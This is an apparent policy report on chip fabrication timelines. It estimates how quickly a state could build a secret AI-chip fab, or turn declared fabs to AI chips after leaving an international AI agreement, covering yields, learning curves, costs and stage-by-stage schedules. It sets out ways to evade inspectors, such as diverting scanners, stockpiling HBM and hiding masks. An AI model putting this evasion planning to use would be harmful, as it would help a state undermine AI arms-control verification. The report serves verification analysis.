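Engineers start a batch of wafers, usually 25, and send it through the whole process. At the end, a tester records which dies fail and how. Suppose the memory blocks on many dies fail in the same way. The engineers slice through a failed die, examine it under an electron microscope and find that two neighbouring wires touch. The fab prints that layer in two exposures, and the engineers suspect the second is misaligned by a few nanometres. They correct the alignment for half of the next batch and leave the other half unchanged. If the corrected half has fewer failures, they change the recipe for the whole line and turn to the next most common fault.

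A small improvement is hard to see in one batch. At a yield of 10 percent, 12 wafers of H100-sized dies contain about 76 good dies. If the correction raises the yield to 12 percent, the other 12 wafers contain about 91, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Engineers therefore repeat the test or measure the wires directly. A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month can start 40 batches, enough for many experiments at once.

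Engineers can sometimes get an answer within days, before any dies are finished, by running a few wafers through only the steps in question. Inspection machines also catch some flaws partway through the line. But a fault that depends on how an early step affects a late one may show up only in the final test.

### How many cycles fit in a year

The wait for finished dies limits how often engineers can learn from a complete run. In a working fab, the cycle time equals the number of wafers in the fab divided by the number started each month. For a fab that doesn't exist yet, engineers can estimate it from the number of mask layers, meaning the patterned layers that each need their own mask:

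cycle time = mask layers × days per layer

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017) quotes Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and the best take 0.8. Other estimates run from 1.3 to 2.8 days. After comparing them, the engineering website EmbeddedRelated considers Leachman's figures slightly optimistic and estimates 1 to 2 days, probably closer to 2.

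The next table uses Semiconductor Engineering's layer counts. The last column assumes 1.5 days per layer, plus 20 days to test the dies, find the fault and choose a correction.

| Node | Mask layers | Cycle time at 1 day per layer | At 1.5 days | At 2 days | Learning cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 45 days | 68 days | 90 days | 4.2 |
| 14 nm | 60 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 3.3 |
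| 7 nm | 80–85 | 83 | 124 | 165 | 2.5 |
| 5 nm without EUV | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 2.1 |

Fixing a fault in four attempts, each depending on the result of the last, would take just under a year at 28 nm and about 19 months at 7 nm. The 7 nm layer count was a forecast and may be too high for SMIC, since Patel and colleagues put its 7 nm process at a little over 60 layers. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could cut at least a month from the cycle time at 7 nm, though ASML sells the machines.

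Wafers spend most of their cycle time waiting for machines. In a simple model of a queue for one machine,

average wait = processing time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the machine is busy. At 85 percent, a wafer waits nearly six times as long as the machine takes to process it. At 44 percent, it waits only 0.8 times as long. That is about how busy the average machine would be on the small 7 nm line described earlier, where 90 machines do the work of 40. A small secret fab could therefore have a shorter cycle time than a commercial one, provided that the government didn't fill every machine with production wafers.

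Appleyard and her colleagues describe a memory maker, which they call Supreme Technologies, that developed a process in a small fab with at most one each of several critical machines. Queues formed and experiments took longer. Managers then told the fab to make chips for sale as well, which took engineers away from the unfinished process.

Rapidus processes wafers one at a time and promises to finish 2 nm wafers in 50 days instead of the usual 120, or in 15 days for urgent batches (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). At 15 days per batch, engineers could complete about ten learning cycles a year, but Rapidus has yet to show that it can work this fast in production.

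### The learning curve

Economists usually measure learning by cumulative output, the total number of chips or wafers made so far. The usual formula is

D = D₁ × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, D₁ is the defect density when Q equals 1, and b sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of output cuts the defect density by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that share is 20 percent. Ten doublings then cut the defect density by almost 90 percent, but they take about 1,000 times the initial output.

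Small fabs are at a disadvantage under this formula. After a year, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month has made 20 times as many wafers as one that starts 1,000, which is 4.3 more doublings of total output. If both began with the same defect density and cut it by 20 percent with each doubling, the small fab would have 2.6 times the defect density of the large one.

In the best-known measurement, Irwin and Klenow used 32 companies' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM chips from 1974 to 1992. The companies didn't publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They found that costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of output, though one set of estimates ranged from 10 to 27 percent. The previously accepted figure, 28 percent, came from simple comparisons of average prices with total output.

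How much defect density must fall to cut costs by 20 percent depends on the starting yield. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, the cost of a good die falls by 20 percent when the yield rises by a quarter. For an H100-sized die, raising the yield from 10 to 12.5 percent takes a 10 percent cut in defect density, while raising it from 44 to 55 percent takes a 27 percent cut. The study is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly a fab can remove defects.

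In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) studied the yields of new processes and concluded that learning comes from deliberate work to improve them, not just from making more chips. A company could speed up learning by assigning more engineers to experiments, though this slowed progress on other processes in the same fab. This finding is more favorable to a secret fab than the formula is, because a government can add engineers and experiments more easily than it can hide a larger fab.

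### What passes between firms and sites

Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much companies learn from one another. A chip made by another company taught a firm about 0.3 times as much as a chip of its own:

experience = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output

The rest of the industry typically made more than three times as much as any one firm, so a firm could gain about as much experience from other firms' output as from its own, or more. Knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them. It did not carry over well from one generation of chips to the next, with a sizeable effect in only two of seven cases.

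Irwin and Klenow's data couldn't show how the knowledge spread, but they suggest it may have spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and informal exchanges between engineers. A secret fab would lose most of these contacts, although its government could still hire people and steal documents. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on individual plants, so they couldn't test whether one site learns from another owned by the same company. Engineers at IBM reported in 1982 that plants in Vermont and Germany quickly adopted each other's improvements. A 1988 study of Japan's industry argued that such knowledge transfers only partly, because yields often depend on conditions in a particular plant.

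Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost when a process moves from a development fab to a production fab. New processes did better if the two fabs were close together and had the same equipment. A secret fab could use the same machines as the declared fab, but building it nearby would make it easier to find.

Appleyard and her colleagues add that fabs whose new processes began with very high defect densities struggled to catch up with those that began well, especially at what were then the finest nodes. But one process in their data, for 4-megabit DRAM, recovered from a very bad start. In its second month, each good die cost $1,466 more than the best producer's. A die would have cost about $15 if every one had worked. By the 11th month, no other process in the sample had a better yield.

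They also compared Supreme Technologies with a company they call Multiplex Electronics. At Supreme, about 90 percent of the steps in the new process were new, compared with a typical 50 to 55 percent, and the project ran about a year late. Multiplex kept at least 70 percent of its steps from one generation to the next. It required nearly identical equipment and settings at every site, brought engineers from the receiving fab to the first one for six months to a year, and gave them a binder that included known patterns of failure. It also kept the original line running for at least a year after the transfer so that engineers could compare the new line with it. Multiplex had taken about six years to put all this in place.

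### TSMC's ramps and Intel's delay

In August 2020, TSMC's 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 flaws per cm², and the company expected that to fall below 0.10 once high-volume production began that autumn, according to DV Hardware's *TSMC*. The 5 nm process had fewer flaws than the 7 nm process did at the same stage, perhaps because one EUV step can replace about four DUV steps.

The process had looked much worse a few months earlier. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, published in late 2019 when TSMC was making trial wafers, inferred a defect density of 1.27 per cm² from a test chip. At that density, about 30 percent of phone chips and almost no H100s would work. The later figure came from TSMC's own chart rather than a test chip, so the real improvement was probably less than twelvefold. By 2023, Patel and colleagues put the defect density of TSMC's 5 nm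 and 6 nm processes at about 0.07 per cm².

In April 2025, two quarters before mass production, TSMC's 2 nm process had a lower defect density than its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. This seems to conflict with Irwin and Klenow's finding that little experience carries over from one chip generation to the next. But their study covered DRAM costs decades earlier, and TSMC may have gained as much from better development work as from past output.

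Intel's 10 nm process shows that experience doesn't guarantee a smooth ramp. The process is about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm, and Intel developed it without EUV. In 2015, Intel postponed its first 10 nm chips from 2016 to the second half of 2017. It shipped a small number in 2018 and reached volume production only in 2019, about three years late. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, blamed an attempt to shrink the transistors too much in one step, so that some layers needed as many as six rounds of patterning. Intel had more money, engineers and wafers than any secret fab would have, but a state copying a 7 nm process today would at least know which approach works.

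### SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates for its 7 nm process seem to disagree widely. In 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that the process allegedly had a defect density of 0.14 per cm², and called the yield good. They rejected others' claims that only 10 percent of SMIC's phone chips worked. In November 2024, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put yields at about 50 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 20 percent for the 910C. In February 2025, the Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at close to 40 percent, double the level a year earlier.

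The table converts these figures to defect densities, which are easier to compare. The conversion uses the simple yield formula and assumed die areas of 100 mm² for a phone chip and 665 mm² for an Ascend die.

| Estimate | Chip | Yield | Implied flaws per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other commentators, 2023 | Phone chip | 10% | 2.3 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2023 | Phone chip | 87% | 0.14 (reported) |
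| Reuters, 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | 0.10 |
| Reuters, 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | 0.24 |
| Financial Times, 2025 | Latest Ascend | 40% | 0.14 |

Apart from the 10 percent claim, the estimates are fairly close. A defect density of 0.14 gives a good yield for a phone chip but about 39 percent for an Ascend die, so press reports of "good" and "poor" yields may describe the same process. Packaging could partly explain the low figure for the 910C, since each processor contains two dies. At a defect density of 0.14, a wafer would have about 20 perfect H100-sized dies, compared with 28 at 0.1.

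The defect density also leaves out parametric yield, the share of intact dies that meet their targets for speed and power. In 2023, Patel and colleagues called this the more important unknown, and in a 2024 article on Huawei's fab network they repeated rumours of poor parametric yields on large dies. None of these figures comes from SMIC or an independent test, and TSMC made some of the dies in the 910C.

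Even less is known about SMIC's 5 nm-class yields. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected ASML's immersion scanners to be accurate enough for acceptable yields at 5 nm, though lower than with EUV. In early 2025, the South Korean broker Kiwoom Securities estimated SMIC's 5 nm yield at about a third of TSMC's. If TSMC's yield for a phone chip was 90 percent, SMIC's would be about 30 percent, which implies 1.2 flaws per cm². With that many flaws, an H100-sized die would almost never work. But Kiwoom made its estimate before SMIC's N+3 process appeared in a product, and the transistor density of that process turned out to be about the same as that of TSMC's 6 nm.

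### Arizona's quick start

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best recent example of a copied process. In October 2024, six months after the fab's first engineering wafers, Fortune reported that the fab's share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, citing the head of TSMC's American business. Six months allows only one or two full learning cycles, so most of the learning must have come from Taiwan.

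The claim comes from TSMC, applies to early production and doesn't identify the chips, but its finance chief later said much the same about the fab in full production. The 4 nm process is a refined version of the 5 nm process TSMC had run since 2020, and hundreds of TSMC engineers had moved to Arizona with the technology. If a state copied a process its own engineers were still struggling with, the new fab would start with the same problems as the original.

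### A secret fab's first three years

Like Arizona, a secret 7 nm fab might copy its process from another fab, in this case a declared one, and use that fab's records and some of its staff. But it would probably have less help from the machines' makers. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2024 that Chinese fabs cut off from foreign equipment and service would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. They gave no data for this prediction. Six months is little more than one learning cycle at 7 nm, and if machines drifted out of adjustment in that time, engineers might have trouble telling whether the recipe or a machine was at fault.

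In this example, a line starts 1,000 wafers a month and makes H100-sized dies at 7 nm. The first wafers come out in the fourth month, and the defect density falls by 20 percent with each doubling of output. After the first 1,000 wafers, it is 0.3 per cm² for the copied process, about twice SMIC's alleged level, and 1.3 per cm² for the newly developed process. The second figure is close to AnandTech's for TSMC's trial production, which is optimistic for an inexperienced team. The last two columns show how many processors the line could make if each used four small dies instead of one large one.

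| Month | Flaws per cm², copied | Flaws per cm², new | Good large dies, copied | Good large dies, new | Four-die processors, copied | Four-die processors, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 5,500 | 2 | 41,000 | 5,300 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 11,000 | 40 | 49,000 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 19,000 | 340 | 56,000 | 20,000 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 25,000 | 1,200 | 60,000 | 28,000 |
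| 36 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 29,000 | 2,000 | 62,000 | 32,000 |
| Total over 36 months | – | – | 720,000 | 31,000 | 1,900,000 | 790,000 |

With large dies, the copied process yields more than 20 times as many dies over the three years as the new process. At 1.8 dies per H100-equivalent, its total equals about 400,000 H100s, compared with 17,000 for the new process. It would pass 100,000 H100-equivalents in the 15th month. The estimate in the earlier comparison of nodes was shorter, at six and a half months, because it assumed a defect density of 0.1 from the start and left out the first cycle time.

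The large-die figures for the new process are very uncertain. With 10 percent learning per doubling, the low end of Irwin and Klenow's range, the line would make about 120 good dies in the 36th month. With 27 percent, the high end, it would make about 7,200. With 20 percent, it would make about 6,400 if flaws clustered as in the earlier example.

A larger line would also learn faster if learning depends on output. With 5,000 wafer starts a month, the new process would yield 14,000 good large dies in the 12th month, about 40 times as many as the smaller line would, using five times as many wafers. The difference would be smaller if Hatch and Mowery are right that learning depends more on engineers' experiments than on output.

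Small dies would help the new process most. With four dies per processor, it too would pass 100,000 H100-equivalents in the 15th month, before packaging losses. Over three years, it would make slightly more processors than the copied process with large dies. But the table doesn't include the time needed to develop the new process, which took SMIC several years.

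## Total time and cost by route and node

A state that already runs a 7 nm fab could probably build a secret copy with diverted machines and have its first working chips about four years after deciding to start. It could have 100,000 H100-equivalents about seven months later, for about $4 billion in capital. If it had to wait for domestically made scanners, reaching the same stock could take four and a half to fifteen years.

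### A 7 nm fab with diverted machines

The example is a line with 5,000 wafer starts a month on an existing industrial site, where engineers copy the process from a declared fab. China, for example, has a process to copy. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Huawei had run tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI die on SMIC's most advanced processes.

| Stage | Months after the decision | Basis |
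|---|---|---|
| Choose a site and adapt existing drawings | 0–6 | Exyte's schedule for Taiwan |
| Build until the cleanroom is ready for machines | 6–36 | Middle of the range for a secret conversion |
| Recruit and train 1,250 people | 6–30 | Length of TSMC's longer apprenticeships |
| Design the processor, stockpile HBM, set up packaging | 0–46 | Assumption |
| Move, install and qualify the machines | 36–46 | Near the middle of the range for diversion |
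| Trial run and corrections | 46–51 | One learning cycle at 7 nm |
| Production of 100,000 H100-equivalents | 51–57 | Learning curve for a copied process |

The trial run produces the first working chips in month 50. In the formula for the total time, planning and construction take 36 months, equipping 10, raising the yield 5 and accumulation 6, which adds up to 57 months, or four years and nine months. Staffing takes 24 months but doesn't add to the total because it overlaps with construction.

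Staffing, chip design and the memory stockpile have plenty of time to spare. The other stages must happen in sequence, so a delay in any of them pushes back the final date by the same amount.

The last stage is short because the line is large for its purpose. At 7 nm it takes 1.8 dies to match an H100, and packaging might waste a tenth of them, so the state needs 200,000 good dies to match 100,000 H100s. If the defect density falls with the number of wafers made, the first month's finished production wafers have about 0.18 defects per cm² and contain 74,000 good dies. The next month adds 99,000 and the one after that 114,000, which takes the total past 200,000 in the sixth month of production. If engineers on this line learned no faster than those on a line a fifth of its size, the total would pass 200,000 in the eighth month.

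The line would reach a million H100-equivalents around month 69, only a year after the first 100,000, if the state had five million HBM stacks for them. Aiming for 10,000 instead of 100,000 would save only two months. Most of the time goes into getting the fab running, so the total depends little on how many chips the state aims for.

The building and its utilities would cost about $1 billion and the machines $1.8 billion. Four spare immersion scanners would add $300 million. Packaging is harder to price. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* gives $2 billion to $3.5 billion for each phase of a commercial packaging plant. The secret project would need a much smaller line, assumed here to cost $600 million.

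An HBM fab would cost at least $20 billion according to the same article, five times as much as the rest of the project. Stockpiling 500,000 stacks would be far cheaper, at about $100 million to $200 million for an assumed $200 to $400 each, if the state can buy them in time. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei similarly stockpiled dies and HBM before export controls took effect.

The total is about $3.8 billion, or $770,000 per monthly wafer start. Exyte's example of a large commercial fab costs around $400,000 per monthly wafer start, excluding packaging and memory. Wages would add about $125 million a year. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, so the first batch of secret chips would cost more than buying chips openly, but later batches would be much cheaper.

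### Estimates for each node

The next table extends the calculation to other nodes. The figures are this report's own estimates for 5,000 wafer starts a month, and times run from the decision to build. The home-made columns apply to China from late 2026.

| Node | Bought or diverted: years to first chips | Years to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Home-made: years to first chips | Years to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
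|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 3–5.5 | 3.5–7.5 | $1–4 billion | 3–5.5 | 4–8 | $1.5–4.5 billion |
| 14 nm | 3–5.5 | 3.5–7 | $1.5–5 billion | 3–9 | 3.5–11 | $1.5–5.5 billion |
| 7 nm, DUV immersion | 3–6 | 3–7 | $2–6 billion | 4–13 | 4.5–15 | $2–7 billion |
| 5 nm, EUV | 3–6 | 3–7 | $2–7 billion | 6–19 | 6.5–21 | $2.5–8 billion |

The inputs are as follows.

| Input | 28 nm | 14 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | Basis |
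|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and construction (months) | 27–48 | 27–48 | 27–48 | 27–48 | Exyte's schedules, plus two to three years for a secret conversion |
| Moving and qualifying diverted machines (months) | 6–15 | 6–15 | 6–15 | 6–15 | Judgement on moving scanners without the maker's help |
| Installing home-made machines (months) | 6–12 | 6–12 | 6–12 | 6–12 | Same as for stockpiled machines |
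| Home-made scanners ready (years) | 1–4 | 2–8 | 4–12 | 6–18 | Forecasts by AI Futures Project and UBS, news of the Shanghai scanners; 14 nm is interpolated |
| One pass through the fab (months) | 1.5–3 | 2–4 | 3–6 | 3–6 | Mask layers at 1 to 2 days each |
| Months of output needed | 10–17 | 6–11 | 3–6 | 2–4 | Learning curve from 0.3 or 0.6 flaws per cm² |
| Building ($ billion) | 0.1–0.8 | 0.3–1.4 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | Kumamoto's cost and Exyte's example |
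| Machines ($ billion) | 0.5–1.5 | 0.7–2.1 | 0.9–2.7 | 1.1–3.2 | Machine counts at $7.5 million each, give or take half |
| Packaging, memory, spare scanners ($ billion) | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | Tom's Hardware for packaging, scaled down; scanner prices; assumed HBM price |

The shortest times with diverted machines assume no trial run before production, and the longest assume two. Home-made machines would behave differently from those in the declared fab, so their columns allow for one to four trial runs. Those columns also include the cost of extra scanners, because the first Chinese models will probably be slow. For instance, at the speed TSMC reached with an early ASML machine in 2015, a 5 nm line of this size would need four EUV scanners instead of two.

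The capital costs exclude developing new machines. That work could cost far more than the fab, but China is already funding it to supply its commercial industry.

With diverted machines, the node makes little difference to the completion date. At 5,000 wafers a month, the extra wafers needed at 28 nm add less than a year to a project that takes several years. At 1,000 wafers a month, they would add far more time. The table leaves out the data centre, which would have to be much larger for chips from the older nodes.

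The 5 nm estimate for diverted machines applies only to a state that already has EUV scanners and engineers who use them. China has no EUV scanners to divert, so the columns for home-made machines apply to it at that node. Buying immersion scanners through third parties could take two to four years, but most of that time would overlap with construction, so this route fits within the ranges for diverted machines.

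With domestically made machines, the slowest stage depends on the node. At 28 nm it is usually construction, because Chinese scanners may be good enough before the cleanroom is ready. At 7 and 5 nm the state would probably have to wait for the scanners. It could delay construction until the scanners were nearly finished, to avoid leaving the fab empty for years.

The estimate in the 14 nm row is uncertain. According to Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24*, the targets for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan include full domestic capability below 22 nm and breakthroughs at finer nodes. AI Futures Project quotes a proposal by Chinese academics and industry executives for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line made entirely with domestic equipment. If China met the 14 nm goal by 2030, scanners would barely delay a secret fab at that node.

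China has missed such goals before. SMEE, founded in 2002 to make DUV scanners, built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost no 90 nm machines since. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use one in its fabs.

Experts also disagree about the scanners. AI Futures Project reports that ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. Even if Patel is right, the EUV machines could still be more than a decade away from mass production, since ASML's own were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

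A state that used diverted scanners and domestic machines for the other steps could keep to the schedule for diverted machines. American Affairs expected that by 2028 every new fab in China could probably run with half its machines made domestically.

### Which changes move the date most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 7 nm example, where the state reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents in month 57.

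| Change | New date (month) | Difference (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the defect density | 56 | −1 |
| Twice the defect density | 60 | +3 |
| New process instead of a copied one, one large die | 70 | +13 |
| New process, four small dies | 57 | 0 |
| Staff ready a year late | 57 | 0 |
| Staff ready only after five years | 71 | +14 |
| 1,000 construction workers instead of 2,000 | 72 | +15 |
| Machines arrive a year late | 69 | +12 |
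| Scanners bought through third parties, taking four years | 59 | +2 |
| Home-made scanners | 59–155 | +2 to +98 |

Machine delivery affects the schedule most. Any delay in delivering the machines delays the factory, and a single missing type can stop the line, whereas staff can be more than a year late without causing a delay. Waiting for home-made scanners could add more than eight years, far more than anything else in the table.

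Doubling the defect density lowers yield but adds only three months, because the line has spare capacity and engineers keep removing flaws. A new process would add 13 months with H100-sized dies, but building the processor from four small dies would avoid that delay. The table excludes the time needed to develop a new process, which would probably take most of the time for a state that couldn't copy an existing one.

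Staffing is a problem mainly for a state without a declared fab. Its engineers might not be ready until five years after the decision, by which time the machines would have been idle for 14 months. It would also have no process to copy and no machines to divert. Because it would face several of these delays together, the shorter times in the main table don't apply to it.

The result for construction workers assumes 7.5 million hours of work, the middle of the range scaled from Exyte's figure. With only 1,000 trusted workers, construction would take 45 months instead of 30. An underground site would take about four years to build, which would move the date to month 75.

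Fab size has a smaller effect. A line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would reach the goal in month 67, ten months later than the larger line, but would need far fewer machines and people. A government that cared more about secrecy than speed might accept the delay.

### How published estimates compare

Very few publications give a time or a cost for a secret fab, and those discussed here don't break either down by stage. Most give a general judgement of how difficult it would be to build one.

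Scher and colleagues consider the AI chip supply chain relatively easy to monitor and hard to replicate secretly because of its bottlenecks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly finds that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". Neither quantifies the difficulty.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that replicating the supply chain would take more than a decade, even for technologically advanced countries. The page is from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, and it describes its proposals as first drafts that readers should not treat as authoritative.

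Building a complete supply chain with its own EUV scanners could plausibly take a decade or more, which is within the 6.5 to 21 years estimated above for a 5 nm fab with home-made machines. But a cheater could have a useful number of chips in about half that time without a complete supply chain, by using diverted scanners, a stockpile of HBM and an older node.

The most direct claim, in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, is that covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because a fab would have to be too large and complex. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true in the coming years, but they don't calculate the size or the time required.

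Their conclusion is reasonable for a state that starts from nothing and wants the best chips. They base it on TSMC's dominance in advanced packaging and on bottlenecks in HBM and EUV scanners. A 7 nm line avoids the EUV bottleneck, and a stockpile of HBM postpones the memory bottleneck. Packaging is their strongest argument against the estimates above, because the $600 million cost of a packaging line is an assumption and a new line might damage many good dies at first.

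Size is a weaker objection. The example needs 240 machines and 4,800 m² of cleanroom, which is small for a chip factory, though still a lot to keep secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as dangerous AI systems need fewer chips. A smaller fab or a simpler, older node would then be enough, but the project would not be much shorter, because even a tiny fab needs a finished building, working machines and a process that its engineers understand.

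The analysis behind Plan A focuses on existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of them, and that a state using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from a secret AI project. For new chips, the plan relies on auditors in the known factories.

Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of those would be 300,000. A state that hid that many would have them on the first day of the agreement, while the fab in the 7 nm example takes almost five years to make 100,000. Within another year, though, the fab could have made 900,000 in total. A secret fab that inspectors failed to find could therefore shorten the estimate of more than a decade. The fab would make less difference by 2029, when Plan A begins, because the world's stock of chips would be much larger,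 and so would the hidden 1.5 percent.

Smuggling finished chips has also been faster than building a fab would be. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 7 nm line would take until month 65 to match that. But smugglers depend on other people making chips and losing track of them, and an agreement would try to stop both.

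In online debates about chip controls, people often base their estimates on the two to three years it takes to build a new commercial fab in Taiwan, or the four to five it took to build TSMC's first in Arizona. These figures are closer to the estimates above because they describe a similar task. The Taiwanese figure is shorter mainly because fabs there have experienced builders, open deliveries and help from the machines' makers. The Arizona fab took about as long as the secret example even though it didn't have to be kept secret, which suggests that the estimate for a secret fab could easily be too low.

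Published costs are higher because they are for larger fabs. A 2024 article in Construction Physics, quoted by Lenz, gives the cost of a modern fab as $10 billion to $20 billion. Semafor's *Musk pressures chipmakers to speed up $25B factory* (2026) gives a cost of $25 billion for a planned AI chip plant in Texas.

The only published figure for fabs described as secret comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. In 2023 it alleged that Huawei was building a hidden network of fabs with about $30 billion in state support, according to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*. Verdict reported that the network included two existing plants Huawei had bought and at least three under construction.

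That averages up to $6 billion per plant, at the top of the range for the 7 nm line. The comparison is rough, because the $30 billion may have paid for more than factories and the plants were probably larger than the example. Huawei was also hiding the plants from export regulators, not treaty inspectors, and it bought foreign machines through its partners.

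## Turning declared fabs to AI chips after leaving an agreement

A state that leaves an agreement openly can avoid almost all the delays of building a secret fab, because its declared fabs already have machines, engineers and a working process. The first new AI processors could be ready immediately or take up to two and a half years, depending mainly on what the fabs were doing before.

The state would also keep any AI chips on its territory. China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of the total. If these chips were in declared data centres inside China, the government could expel the inspectors and start using them the same day. The breakout time of its fabs measures only how fast it could add to that stock.

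### What is left to do

A new AI processor commonly takes two or three years to design. A government that expected to leave the agreement could finish a design beforehand with only engineers and computers, or reuse one from before the agreement. But a design is tied to one manufacturing process, so if a chip was designed for TSMC's 5 nm process, engineers would have to redo much of the work before SMIC could make it.

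*Masks.* The estimates below allow two months to make a set of masks. A state could also make these in advance and hide them.

The first wafers take about four months to pass through a 7 nm fab. Packaging and testing might take another month. If the state had no suitable packaging line, ordering and installing the machines could take 7 to 16 months.

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China could switch aluminium plants' power connections to data centres in under six months. New data centre sites could therefore be ready before a converted fab produces its first chips.

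Memory is probably China's tightest limit. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 240,000 Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM and another 750,000 with slower memory like that used in phones. Chinese companies could also supply the slower memory. Together, the two groups of Ascend 950s would be equivalent to about 500,000 H100s a year, or 41,000 a month.

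*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) gives more weight to the shortage of logic wafers. HBM and logic wafers can both be short at once, because processors with slower memory use up SMIC's wafers without needing any HBM. A government in a breakout could ease the wafer shortage by ordering SMIC to stop making phone chips, but it couldn't create HBM in the same way.

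### Three starting points

The next estimates use SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC can start 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. With 0.14 defects per cm² and a tenth of the dies lost in packaging, each wafer provides about 10 H100-equivalents. The state therefore needs about 10,000 wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100,000 wafers for a million.

A fab already making permitted AI chips turns out finished processors every day, so the state only has to stop sending them to monitored sites. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 73,000 a month. At that rate, the state would have 100,000 in six weeks. If it also switched all its other 7 nm lines to AI chips on the first day, their output would arrive after five months if the masks were ready, and the total would pass a million in the sixth or seventh month. If the state had only Chinese-made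 memory, reaching 100,000 would take two and a half months and reaching a million would take about two years.

A fab making phone or car chips on the same node as AI chips uses the same process, but it needs new masks and has no AI wafers in production. With a finished design, the first processors would come out after seven months. Starting the design after leaving the agreement would add two or three years. Yield would fall because AI dies are larger. In Epoch AI's example, it drops from 70 percent for a phone chip to 12 percent for an 800 mm² die. At that defect density, producing a million H100-equivalents would take more than four months instead of less than two.

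If a fab had shut down and its machines were in storage, engineers would have to reinstall and requalify the machines, which might take 6 to 15 months, depending on how much help they had. One or two trial runs would take another 5 to 10 months, and the first processors would follow 5 months later. The state could make masks and hire staff in the meantime, but former employees might have retired or forgotten details of the process, and new ones would need training.

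| Starting point | First new AI processors (months) | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1 million with China's 2026 memory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted AI chips | 0 | 1.4 | 6 | 24 |
| Phone or car chips, AI design ready | 7 | 7 | 9–11 | 24 |
| Shut down, machines in storage | 16–30 | 16–31 | 18–36 | 24–36 |

The third and fourth columns assume ample memory and packaging, so they are close to the shortest possible times. At full output, SMIC's wafers would supply about a million processors a month, almost nine times Huawei's expected rate in 2026. No Chinese company has shown that it can package that many. The last column assumes that memory makers begin work on the first day, even if the logic fab isn't ready.

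SMIC's real capacity may also be lower. At 20,000 wafers a month, the upper limit in the Nikkei report relayed by Reuters, making a million H100-equivalents on phone-chip lines would take about a year instead of nine months. The report also says China wants to add another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030, but that would hardly shorten the times for converted fabs, because most of the wait comes before the first chip is finished.

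TSMC's most advanced lines are already much larger. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a forecast that this will rise to 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, and that 2 nm capacity will reach nearly 100,000 by the end of the year.

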